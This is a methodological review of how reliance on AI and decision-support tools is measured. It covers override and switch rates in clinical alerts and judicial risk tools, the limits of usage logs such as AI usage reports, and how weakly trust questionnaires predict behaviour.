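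Some tools give a risk score without recommending a decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied an American child-protection agency where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. An algorithm gave the teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. A researcher could count a team's choice not to investigate a high-scoring family as an override, but the override rate would then depend on which scores the researcher considered high.

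### Whether the overrides were justified

A high override rate is no cause for concern if the warnings are bad. To find out whether they are, hospital researchers usually have clinicians judge a sample of overrides using the patients' records. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher extracted the relevant facts for 300 alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, a physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers did not know how often each doctor overrode alerts, so those rates could not influence their judgement.

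Judgments of whether overrides were appropriate vary even more than the override rates. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Some of the variation comes from which alerts clinicians see. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the 62 clinicians who overrode most often at clinics that had screened out many unimportant alerts, and reviewers approved of 68.2% of the overrides. The standard used to judge overrides also matters. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists who checked overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, but they might not challenge a prescription that a panel of reviewers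 would criticise.

Reviewers do not always agree with each other either. Kappa, a common measure of their agreement, is 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the review of 23 studies, but was only 0.28 when the Seoul reviewers judged doctors' responses.

The Seoul reviewers considered 92.4% of responses appropriate, but only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would therefore have been right about 93% of the time. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which an organisation could easily overlook if it checked only whether overrides were justified on average.

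Courts lack comparable reviews, but judges can also be right to depart from a risk tool's recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked.

### What else moves an override rate

A system's override rate can change with its error rate, even if people's willingness to follow it stays the same. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. That works out at about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong half the time and participants had responded to correct and wrong advice in the same way, the override rate would have been about 33%. More errors can also change how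 people respond. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and others that found little difference.

The mix of cases affects override rates at least as much. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had taken such drugs before and about 4% of the time otherwise. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, where more patients may already have been taking these painkillers. A hospital's override rate could therefore rise after it opened a rheumatology clinic, even if no doctor behaved differently.

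What the system recommends also affects how often people override it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who received recommendations from a risk tool. The judge departed from 48% of its recommendations to require cash bail but from only 11% of its recommendations to release the defendant without it. The same judge would probably have overridden a harsher tool more often.

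Alert settings and faults also affect override rates. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found very different override rates at hospitals that used their pumps' safety software about equally, and suggests that the hospitals had configured it differently. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for hospital admissions that also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened a patient's record, so they had good reason to dismiss it.

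The default option determines whether doing nothing counts as following the advice or overriding it. The Seoul alerts were lines of text that needed no response, so a doctor who never noticed one counted as having overridden it. If the software had instead corrected the prescription and let the doctor change it back, the same inattention would have counted as following the advice. Inattention would also count as acceptance with an AI agent that goes ahead unless its user objects.

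Overriding a recommendation can take more effort than accepting it. A pop-up alert may require a doctor to give a reason for overriding it, and a doctor in a hurry might accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid this, or pick the first reason on the list. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" revealed little about why doctors had overridden an alert. Requiring a supervisor to approve every override would probably reduce overrides further, because an employee who disagreed with the system would also have to persuade the supervisor. Managers could mistake the lower override rate for greater confidence in the system.

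### What the person would have decided alone

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design, in which people made an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. Workplace systems more often show their output immediately, so there is no record of what the person would have decided alone.

Agreement can also come from people using the tool to justify their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American courts, found that judges cited risk scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. An override, in turn, can hide the tool's influence. A judge who planned to set bail at $10,000 might set it at $500 after seeing a recommendation to release, and the record would show only that the judge departed from the recommendation.

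Randomly withholding the advice fills part of this gap. The system calculates a recommendation for every case, but a random draw decides whether the person sees it. The two groups of cases are then alike on average, so the agreement rate where the recommendation stayed hidden estimates the match rate where it did not. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the switch rate:

switch = (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) / (1 − agreement when hidden)

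Ben-Michael and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in 75.5% when the judge did. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway. Dividing the difference of 5.6 percentage points by the 30.1% of cases where the judge would have disagreed gives a switch rate of about 0.19, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.32.

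A switch rate of 0.19 means that the judge's final decision still differed from the recommendation in 81% of initial disagreements. That is close to the 79.8% override rate for drug-interaction alerts, which also counts only cases of initial disagreement. The judge's override rate would have been 24.5% if calculated from an ordinary court record.

Researchers can make the same calculation with a separate control group. For one-step experiments, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the AI's advice with people who did not, case by case. If everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, the paper sets the acceptance rate for that case to zero. This lowers the average by treating a case where nobody could switch as one where everybody refused. Leaving such cases out, as researchers do with weight of advice, would avoid the problem.

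Another option is to compare people with themselves. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, had 132 participants classify 256 distorted pictures, alternating between blocks of 48 with an AI's help and 16 without. All participants saw the same pictures in random order, so the researchers could also compare answers to the same picture with and without the AI. They acknowledge that a two-step design makes it easier to separate the AI's influence from the person's own judgement, but they wanted to imitate settings such as hospitals, where the advice is available from the start.

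Withholding advice in some cases measures its average effect but doesn't identify which decisions it changed. Calculating the switch rate this way again assumes that nobody moves away from an answer that matches the tool's. If the Dane County judge had moved towards the tool in 8% of cases and away from it in 2.4%, the difference would still have been 5.6 percentage points, but the true switch rate would have been about 0.27.

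People may also learn from the cases where they see the advice, as the students who estimated distances between capitals did. A judge could learn how the tool weighs a criminal record and do the same when the recommendation is hidden, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomising judges or whole courthouses instead of cases, but they then need enough judges or courthouses to make the groups comparable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials by these choices and by whether they measured how the effect changes as people see more of the algorithm's output.

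*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's tendency to follow a tool can depend on the experiment's design. A judge who sees scores in every case may treat them differently from one who sees them in half of the cases. A switch rate measured in a trial may therefore not hold once an organisation shows the advice to everyone all the time.

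Withholding the recommendation can also detect influence that all four rates would miss. Grimon and Mills randomly gave or denied the child-protection teams access to the risk score, in a trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams with access consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access, although access did not change the overall share of families investigated or lead teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. Measuring agreement with the score would therefore have shown little influence. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

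## Usage logs: how often and how long a system is used

The 73% figure for how often child-protection teams consulted the risk score measures use, regardless of what the teams did next. Most software can produce such counts automatically from a usage log, a record of when and how people used it. A log doesn't by itself show that people relied on the system, but it can be mistaken for evidence of reliance because it is inexpensive and covers everyone with an account.

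### What logs record

Most logs contain at least one of these kinds of data:

| The log records | It leaves out |
|---|---|
| Logins | whether the person did anything after opening the system |
| Queries or messages | whether the person believed or used the answers |
| Time engaged | whether the person was reading, waiting or out of the room |
| Suggestions accepted | whether the person later changed or deleted them |
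| Tasks delegated | whether the person checked the result, or used it at all |

Accepting a suggestion is the logged action most similar to the decisions in the previous section. The share of suggestions that people accept is a form of agreement rate and has the same weaknesses. If a programmer accepts ten lines of code from an assistant and then rewrites nine of them, the log still records ten accepted lines.

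Usage time is hard to interpret. Some tracking tools count a program running in the background as active use, and an AI agent can work for an hour while its user is in a meeting. The log's designer also has to decide when a session ends. Someone who thinks for 15 minutes between two questions has had two sessions if the log ends a session after 10 minutes without activity, but only one if the limit is 30 minutes.

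### Amount of use and kind of use

Information systems researchers have long treated use as a sign of success. *Reconceptualizing System Usage* (Burton-Jones and Straub, 2006) describes several versions of this idea. Researchers studying how organisations introduce software counted a project as a success if employees used the software. In DeLone and McLean's well-known 1992 model, good software benefits a person, and then the organisation, by being used. Use is a reasonable sign of success when people have a choice, because few would keep using a system that didn't help them, but it is a much weaker sign when their employer requires them to use it.

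Researchers also disagreed about what to count. Burton-Jones and Straub sampled 48 articles from 1977 to 2005 and found 14 broad kinds of measure, including connection time, the number of reports requested and the degree of dependence on the system. Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995) had already complained in *Measuring System Usage* that this variety made findings hard to compare. Some studies found that use improved people's performance, and others that it made no difference or did harm.

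Burton-Jones and Straub define use as a person employing one or more features of a system to perform a task. They call a measure "lean" if it records only the presence or amount of use, such as hours. A "rich" measure also covers the features, the user's engagement or the task, such as a count of how many parts of a job someone does with the software. Companies mostly had lean measures. A review they cite found that only two of 31 widely used metrics for information technology concerned use: processor hours and hours logged per employee.

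One study tested three measures of usage on accounting students who had 90 minutes to build an Excel spreadsheet comparing ways to finance a purchase, as part of a graded exam. Afterwards, 171 students gave usable answers about how many minutes they had spent, how absorbed they had been, and whether they had used features suited to the task, such as those for testing different assumptions. Time spent explained about 9% of the variation in marks, and students who spent longer did worse. Use of suitable features explained 22%, and students who used them more did better. Feature use and absorption together explained 26%.

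The students did the whole exam in Excel, so minutes of use were also minutes spent on the exam, and weaker students may have needed longer. A manager who saw only the minutes might instead have concluded that Excel was bad for accountants. Burton-Jones and Straub decline to explain the negative result because they could have explained a positive one just as easily. Their rich measures came from a questionnaire, and students who felt the exam had gone well may have rated themselves generously. However, two coders also rated 46 students' use of suitable features from screen recordings, and these ratings led to the same conclusions.

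Even a rich measure of use does not measure reliance. Burton-Jones and Straub treat dependence on a system as a separate quality that may develop after use, and they regard appropriateness as an evaluation of use.

### Use without reliance, and reliance without use

Suppose an insurer requires its claims handlers to open an AI summary before they close a claim. A handler who opens summaries 40 times a day, but shuts each one immediately and reads the original file, uses the system frequently without relying on it.

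A translator who translates contracts herself and then pastes each one into a chatbot to check for mistakes relies on it a little. A log of only messages and hours may not distinguish her from a colleague who pastes in the foreign text and sends the client the output unchecked. A rich measure would distinguish them because it would record that one asks for corrections and the other for a translation. It would help less with the claims handler, whose log correctly shows that a summary was opened to handle a claim, but not how much the handler relied on it.

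A person can also rely heavily on a system they use only once. Someone with chest pain might ask a chatbot whether it can wait until Monday, and stay at home because the chatbot says yes. In a count of messages, that exchange has the same weight as a request for a recipe.

People may also rely on a system more than their recorded use suggests. If an analyst pastes a chatbot's sales forecast into a shared document, five colleagues may plan their budgets around it without opening the chatbot. If six people share one subscription, the log shows them as one very busy user. People who have learned to think like a system may also consult it less.

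Employees who dislike the approved assistant can use another one on their own phones, where their employer has no log. Even an AI company's log covers only its own service. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, analysed ChatGPT histories donated by people who take part in paid online studies. Of the donors, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no logs from those services.

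### What the logs of AI assistants measure

Chatbot logs make rich measures much easier to produce because they contain the user's written request. Anthropic publishes regular reports on samples of users' conversations with its assistant, Claude. An automated system sorts the conversations by task and by how the user works with Claude, so the company can publish totals without revealing what anyone wrote. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 reported that the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user delegates a complete task, had risen from 27% to 39%.

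The reports also divide conversations into automation, where Claude does the task largely on its own, and augmentation, where it collaborates with the user. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai website as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report. By February 2026, augmentation was at 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

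The rise in directive conversations and the later shift may not reflect growing and then declining reliance. Anthropic added features between the two reports, including file creation and a memory that persists between conversations, and these may have changed what people used Claude for. The figures are also shares of conversations, not totals. If the total number of conversations grew by half while automation fell from 49% to 45%, people would have automated more conversations than before.

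The categories don't correspond to how much a user relies on the AI. A user can delegate a whole report and then check every sentence. Another can spend an hour discussing a diagnosis with Claude and then adopt its opinion, though that conversation would probably count as augmentation.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges part of this problem, writing that it previously could not see Claude's impact outside user sessions. The report presents the first results from a user survey that Anthropic launched in April, and adds hourly data and a classifier for what each conversation produced. The classifier can identify that a conversation produced a contract, for example, but not whether anybody signed it.

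Published logs also use different units of analysis, which affects what their numbers mean. The Economic Index counts conversations, so someone who has fifty a week counts fifty times as much as someone who has one. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week in February. The news site The Decoder reports that the sample contained one million conversations, some from Claude.ai and some from the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. The software may send those requests without anyone involved at the time, so it is unclear whose reliance they would measure.

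For agents, the unit is often a turn, the stretch of work an agent does before it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that turns in the longest-running sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may have been giving the agent more freedom, which would be a change in reliance, but they may also have been giving it longer tasks.

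However, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The growth in autonomy was therefore concentrated in roughly the longest 1% of turns. These figures would be the same whether users carefully checked the code at the end of each long run or accepted it unread.

A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. With an average of fewer than two sessions per person, the sample is good for describing sessions but not for tracking how any one person's habits changed. Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, though they may not be paying attention for all of that time because the agent can work unattended.

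Sehgal and colleagues show that usage can look very different depending on whether researchers count people or submissions. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions those people had made to online studies. They then used an AI classifier to look for submissions where ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. By this measure, 68.4% of the people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of those.

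*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring reliance by classifying what people ask for. The study covers 140,834 messages that 52 people sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, it distinguishes "oracle" use, in which people ask the chatbot to interpret, judge, decide or write on their behalf, from requests for help in doing so themselves. For example, "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is oracle use, while asking what might make such criticism fair is a request for help.

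Each person's oracle requests more than doubled every year, but so did their messages overall, and oracle requests stayed a roughly flat share of all messages. Among personal questions alone, though, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. This is the best evidence of a change in how people use chatbots, because it does not simply reflect more use. The result depends on an AI classifier, which matched each of two human annotators on a little over 70% of messages in a test with nine categories. Cheng and colleagues note that such logs often don't show whether the user followed the advice.

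### Reported and recorded use

Researchers need logs because people may not know how much they use a system, as studies of phones and social media suggest. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 106 effect sizes from studies that had both logs and self-reports. In the 66 that compared reported with logged use, the correlation was 0.38, so people's reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in their logged use. The other 40 compared logs with questionnaires about problematic use, such as smartphone addiction scales, and the correlation was 0.25.

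Parry and colleagues also examined 49 comparisons of average reported and logged use. The reported average was within 5% of the logged average in only three (6%), too high in 23 and too low in 23. In one extreme case, 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes, while the logged average was 4. Because these are group averages, the 6% is not the share of individuals who report accurately. A group's average can be right because its members' errors cancel out.

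Because some people overestimate their use and others underestimate it, researchers cannot correct self-reports by a fixed percentage. Several studies also found that accuracy depends on how much the person uses the medium, and one found that it depends on the person's well-being. If a survey finds that happy and unhappy people differ in use, part of that difference could therefore come from how accurately each group estimates. The hours of AI use in Stack Overflow's survey of programmers are also self-reported, although nobody knows whether the errors are as large for AI as for phones.

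Recent studies suggest that people misjudge their use of AI as well. Cheng and colleagues' participants ranked the ways they had used AI before seeing an analysis of their messages, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked asking the chatbot to decide for them third, but it came first in the logs. They ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives second, but it came second to last in the logs. Participants may have understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, but 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis accurately reflected their use. Many were surprised by it, and one wrote of feeling "a little gross".

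These participants understated how often they let the AI make a judgement for them and overstated how often they asked it for help in forming their own. Questionnaires about how people use AI may therefore make them look more independent than they are. The study had 52 participants, all of whom already used AI for personal questions, so it is too early to say how general the pattern is.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar gap between prediction and behaviour. One group said whether they would prefer to do each of a set of short tasks alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. For the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%, and some people used the chatbot to add 27 and 56. Because the study compared different people and asked about preferences rather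 than past use, it doesn't show that anyone misremembered. It does suggest that asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

People may also know how much they use AI and prefer not to say. Sehgal and colleagues tested this with 2,500 online workers. When asked directly, 11.3% admitted having used AI to help with a study. Other workers took part in a list experiment. Some saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list with the sensitive statement added. They reported only how many statements were true, which kept their individual answers private. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. That estimate was 14.2%, too close to 11.3% to show that people had been hiding their AI use.

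The logs showed that 68.4% of the donors had used ChatGPT for a study. All the donors used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. If those weekly users had behaved like the donors, around 43% of the whole survey sample should have reported using AI for a study, even if nobody else had. Forgetting could explain much of the gap between logged and reported use, since donors averaged about 1,750 recorded submissions and had used ChatGPT for very few of them. With so many submissions per person, an occasional classifier error could also cause someone who had never used ChatGPT for a study to be counted as having done so.

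Self-reports can differ just as sharply between recruitment platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used AI to fill it out, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific said yes, compared with 38.8% on MTurk. The survey page had also recorded copying and pasting, and these records had already flagged 89.5% of the people who admitted using AI. Some of the rest may have been clicking at random, so an admission of AI use is not always reliable either.

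Online workers are a special case because they work for strangers and are paid by the task. They also run little risk when they use AI against instructions. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with a payment decision in which the worker had used AI despite a clear prohibition, and all 60 were paid. An employee whose company forbids outside chatbots has more to lose by admitting to using one. Where managers reward AI use, employees have a reason to exaggerate how much they use it.

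### Coverage and change over time

A log does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and it can include people who would never answer a survey. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) analysed log data from 77,543 students enrolled at a distance-learning university, while a large Swedish survey on the same subject had 5,894 respondents. With a full list of enrolled students, researchers can also count those who never opened the assistant, but they can't tell which students used a different chatbot at home.

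Logs are also the best of the four measures for following change, because they accumulate without repeated questioning. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in AI-assisted submissions over more than three years, while chatbots improved enormously. Cheng and colleagues could compare people with their own earlier messages, which rules out that oracle use rose only because new users had joined. A survey allows this comparison only if it started years ago and the same people were asked the same questions throughout.

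These advantages are weaker when researchers depend on donated logs. Cheng and colleagues began with 932 people, of whom 139 met the criteria and 52 finished. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their chat histories were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves to them than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically but could not adjust for any they had not measured. An employer's log of its own system avoids this self-selection among the people it covers, and it may be the only record of how their use changed after a new model arrived or after the system made a serious mistake. But if use stays level after a mistake, the employer cannot tell from the log whether people went on trusting the system or started checking its answers.

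## Stated trust: what questionnaires measure and how well they predict behaviour

If usage logs don't show whether people still trust a system, an employer can ask them. Researchers usually do this with a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements about the system, then average the ratings into a trust score. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists 16 kinds of self-report measure that researchers had used by 2020.

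### What the questionnaires ask

Three well-known trust scales are Jian, Bisantz and Drury's checklist (2000), Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale (2000), and Körber's trust in automation scale. Many researchers instead ask only one question.

| Instrument | Questions | Typical content, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Jian's checklist | 12 | The system is deceptive. Its actions could do harm. I can depend on it. |
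| Madsen and Gregor's scale | 25 | I understand how it behaves. Its advice is competent. I would miss it if it were gone. |
| Körber's scale | 19 | It can do the job. I know similar systems. Its developers mean well. |
| Single rating | 1 | How much do you trust this system, from 0 to 10? |

Jian's checklist is the most widely used scale with a published source. People rate each of its statements from 1 to 7. Five statements express distrust. Researchers who want a single score reverse those ratings before averaging, while others report trust and distrust separately.

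Madsen and Gregor designed their scale for software that advises on decisions. It has five questions on each of five topics: how understandable, competent and reliable the system seems, how attached the person is to it, and how much faith they have in it. Researchers often average all 25 answers, so greater understanding and greater faith both raise the score, although they may affect oversight in opposite ways. A reviewer who understands a system may know where it tends to fail, while one who has faith in it may not look for failures.

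A single-question trust rating takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it after every decision to track changes in trust. But they can't tell what each user has in mind, since one may be rating the system's accuracy and another the company that made it. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the most common method is a scale that researchers write for their own study, often with only one question.

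### Propensity, trust and intention

Propensity to trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, including ones they have never used. Trust in a particular system is their current judgement of that system, which changes with experience. Intention is what they plan to do. A nurse may trust machines in general, distrust the hospital's dosing software after two bad suggestions, and still intend to use it because the alternative is slower.

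Some questionnaires measure both a person's general tendency to trust and their opinion of one system. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) lists the general tendency, called propensity, among the six topics that Körber's scale covers. A researcher who averages all 19 answers on that scale therefore mixes the two.

Propensity to trust should matter most at the start, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that its influence fades as people gain experience. It may also work mainly by affecting how people judge each piece of advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, general trust in AI was modestly associated with trust in the advice and with willingness to rely on it (coefficients of 0.20 and 0.23). Both coefficients fell to about 0.05 once the researchers accounted for people's judgements of the advice, such as its quality and safety.

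Willingness to rely is an intention, so even the second coefficient relates one questionnaire answer to another. Studies that predict intention from trust often measure both in the same sitting. Someone who tends to give high ratings, or wants to please the researcher, will score higher on both. These studies can show that people's answers are consistent, but not how people will behave.

### Faults in the scales

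Jian's checklist begins with its five statements of distrust. Someone who has just denied that a navigation app is deceptive and harmful may feel committed to praising it in the seven statements that follow, so the order alone could raise the score. Randomising the order would reduce this risk. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that popular measures may be flawed, citing a 2019 critique by Gutzwiller and colleagues.

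Wording can raise scores too, because some people agree with almost anything. The propensity scale in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has five statements in favour of AI and one against, each rated from 1 to 5. Someone who ticks 5 for all six contradicts themselves but still averages 4.3 after the researcher reverses the rating for the unfavourable statement. Someone who ticks 7 throughout Jian's checklist averages 4.5, much closer to that scale's midpoint of 4, because its favourable and unfavourable statements nearly balance. However, this balance also means that a person with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust a system gets almost the same score as someone with no opinion.

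The original evidence for the checklist was also weak. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires hosted by George Mason University, note that Jian and colleagues tested single words during development, although the finished checklist consists of statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements, and they found no report of a validity test. Later work has partly filled this gap. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 2025 validation by McGrath and colleagues for current AI applications, in which scores on the full checklist and on a three-item version changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was.

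Two trust scales can measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared Jian's checklist with a scale adapted from Madsen and Gregor's and concluded that each measured something distinct. It is also common for questionnaires to use different names for overlapping factors, so in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) mapped how the terms correspond.

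Researchers often defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its questions. In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between questions is 0.3, alpha is 0.56 for three questions, 0.84 for 12 and 0.91 for 25. Razin and Feigh set 0.7 as the minimum for an experimental scale, so a long questionnaire can pass easily where a short one fails, even if its questions are no more closely related. A high alpha also doesn't show what the questions have in common, which could be trust or a general liking for the product.

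Researchers who use a well-tested scale may drop statements, reword them for a new product or change the number of response options. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers alterations to the trust in automated systems scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. Each change may be sensible for the study it was made for, but it makes that study's scores hard to compare with those from other studies.

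### Correlations with behaviour

Researchers who measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observation can check whether trust predicts reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, recommends measuring the two separately in this way.

Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists 25 correlations, from 10 studies, between people's trust ratings and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The mean correlation was 0.15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two people will also be the one who relies more on the automation about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Patton calls the mean weighted, but it matches the simple average of the listed correlations.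 Weighting them by number of participants gives a similar mean, between 0.16 and 0.17.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from only six people, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong in a group that small about one time in nine. The correlation may also depend on the kind of behaviour measured. In a sample of 98 people from a study by Huegli and colleagues, trust had correlations of −0.22 and −0.03 with heeding the automation's alarms, but 0.20 and 0.13 with accepting its silence as a sign that all was well. A single trust score might therefore be a poor predictor of whether someone will act on a warning, even if it weakly predicts whether they will accept the absence of one.

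In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, a later published version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024) again found a low average correlation between the two across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that as reliability rose, trust ratings increased twice as fast as dependence.

Trust and dependence can both rise when a system improves, even if the more trusting people in a group don't depend on it more than the others. But a company that tracked only stated trust after an upgrade would probably overestimate how much behaviour had changed, because raising a rating takes no effort, while using the system more may mean changing how one works.

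### The Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four five-minute runs of a computer test that imitates the multitasking of flight, in which they monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in two runs and 90% reliable in the other two. When their performance dropped, a prompt suggested using the automation.

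The aviators filled in a six-item propensity-to-trust scale beforehand and Jian's checklist after each run. Those with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in the automation. But neither score predicted how long they used it, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt. The automation's reliability also had no detectable effect on use.

The type of task mattered far more. Across the 68 runs, aviators chose to automate resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Workload predicted whether they followed prompts, with workload ratings averaging about 21 when they followed one and 16 when they did not.

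With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were Patton's 0.15, researchers would fail to detect it about nine times in ten with a sample this small. They would need roughly 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures apply most directly to the propensity scale, which each aviator completed once. The four checklist scores per person add some information, but they still come from only 17 people.

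Ranes and colleagues therefore cannot rule out an effect of trust on use, but their result makes a very strong effect unlikely, at least on this test. The differences between tasks were large enough to detect in a small group. They acknowledge the small sample and suggest that the aviators may have considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough while managing four tasks.

### A stronger correlation in fact-checking

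A larger study found a closer link. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish fact-checks. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict, could open the evidence behind it, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Their scores on a trust scale completed at the end had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they had used the AI's verdicts, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, in about 64% of pairs of participants, the one with the higher trust score would have used the verdicts more often.

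The design may have raised the correlation. Participants rated their trust after making their choices, so those who had used most of the verdicts may have reported high trust to be consistent with those choices. The scale covered intentions as well as beliefs. Choosing to use an AI's verdict in an imaginary job, for a fixed payment, is also close to stating trust.

Researchers also use these terms loosely. Sun (2026) reprints the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, but calls the trust scale "subjective reliance". A reader of the thesis alone could take 0.425 for a correlation between two measures of reliance.

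Warren and colleagues also report correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and agreement within the experiment's three groups, which saw different explanations. These labels cannot be right, because three negative correlations could combine into a positive one of 0.425 only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and agreement. The groups used between 52% and 58% of the verdicts, and their trust did not detectably differ. The three figures probably describe the relationship between trust and use of the evidence, since their average, −0.29, is the same as the correlation reported for that relationship.

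Four of the AI's eight verdicts were wrong, and participants used 36% of those, compared with 73% of the correct ones. The correlation of 0.425 covers both correct and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the more trusting participants accepted more of the AI's errors or only more of its correct verdicts.

### Asking just before a decision

Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust repeatedly, which gave the ratings a better chance of predicting behaviour. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an initial answer, saw an AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Every decision after the first therefore came soon after a trust rating.

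The researchers took the decisions where people had initially disagreed with the AI, grouped them by the latest trust rating, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer in each group. The correlation between trust and switch rate was 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

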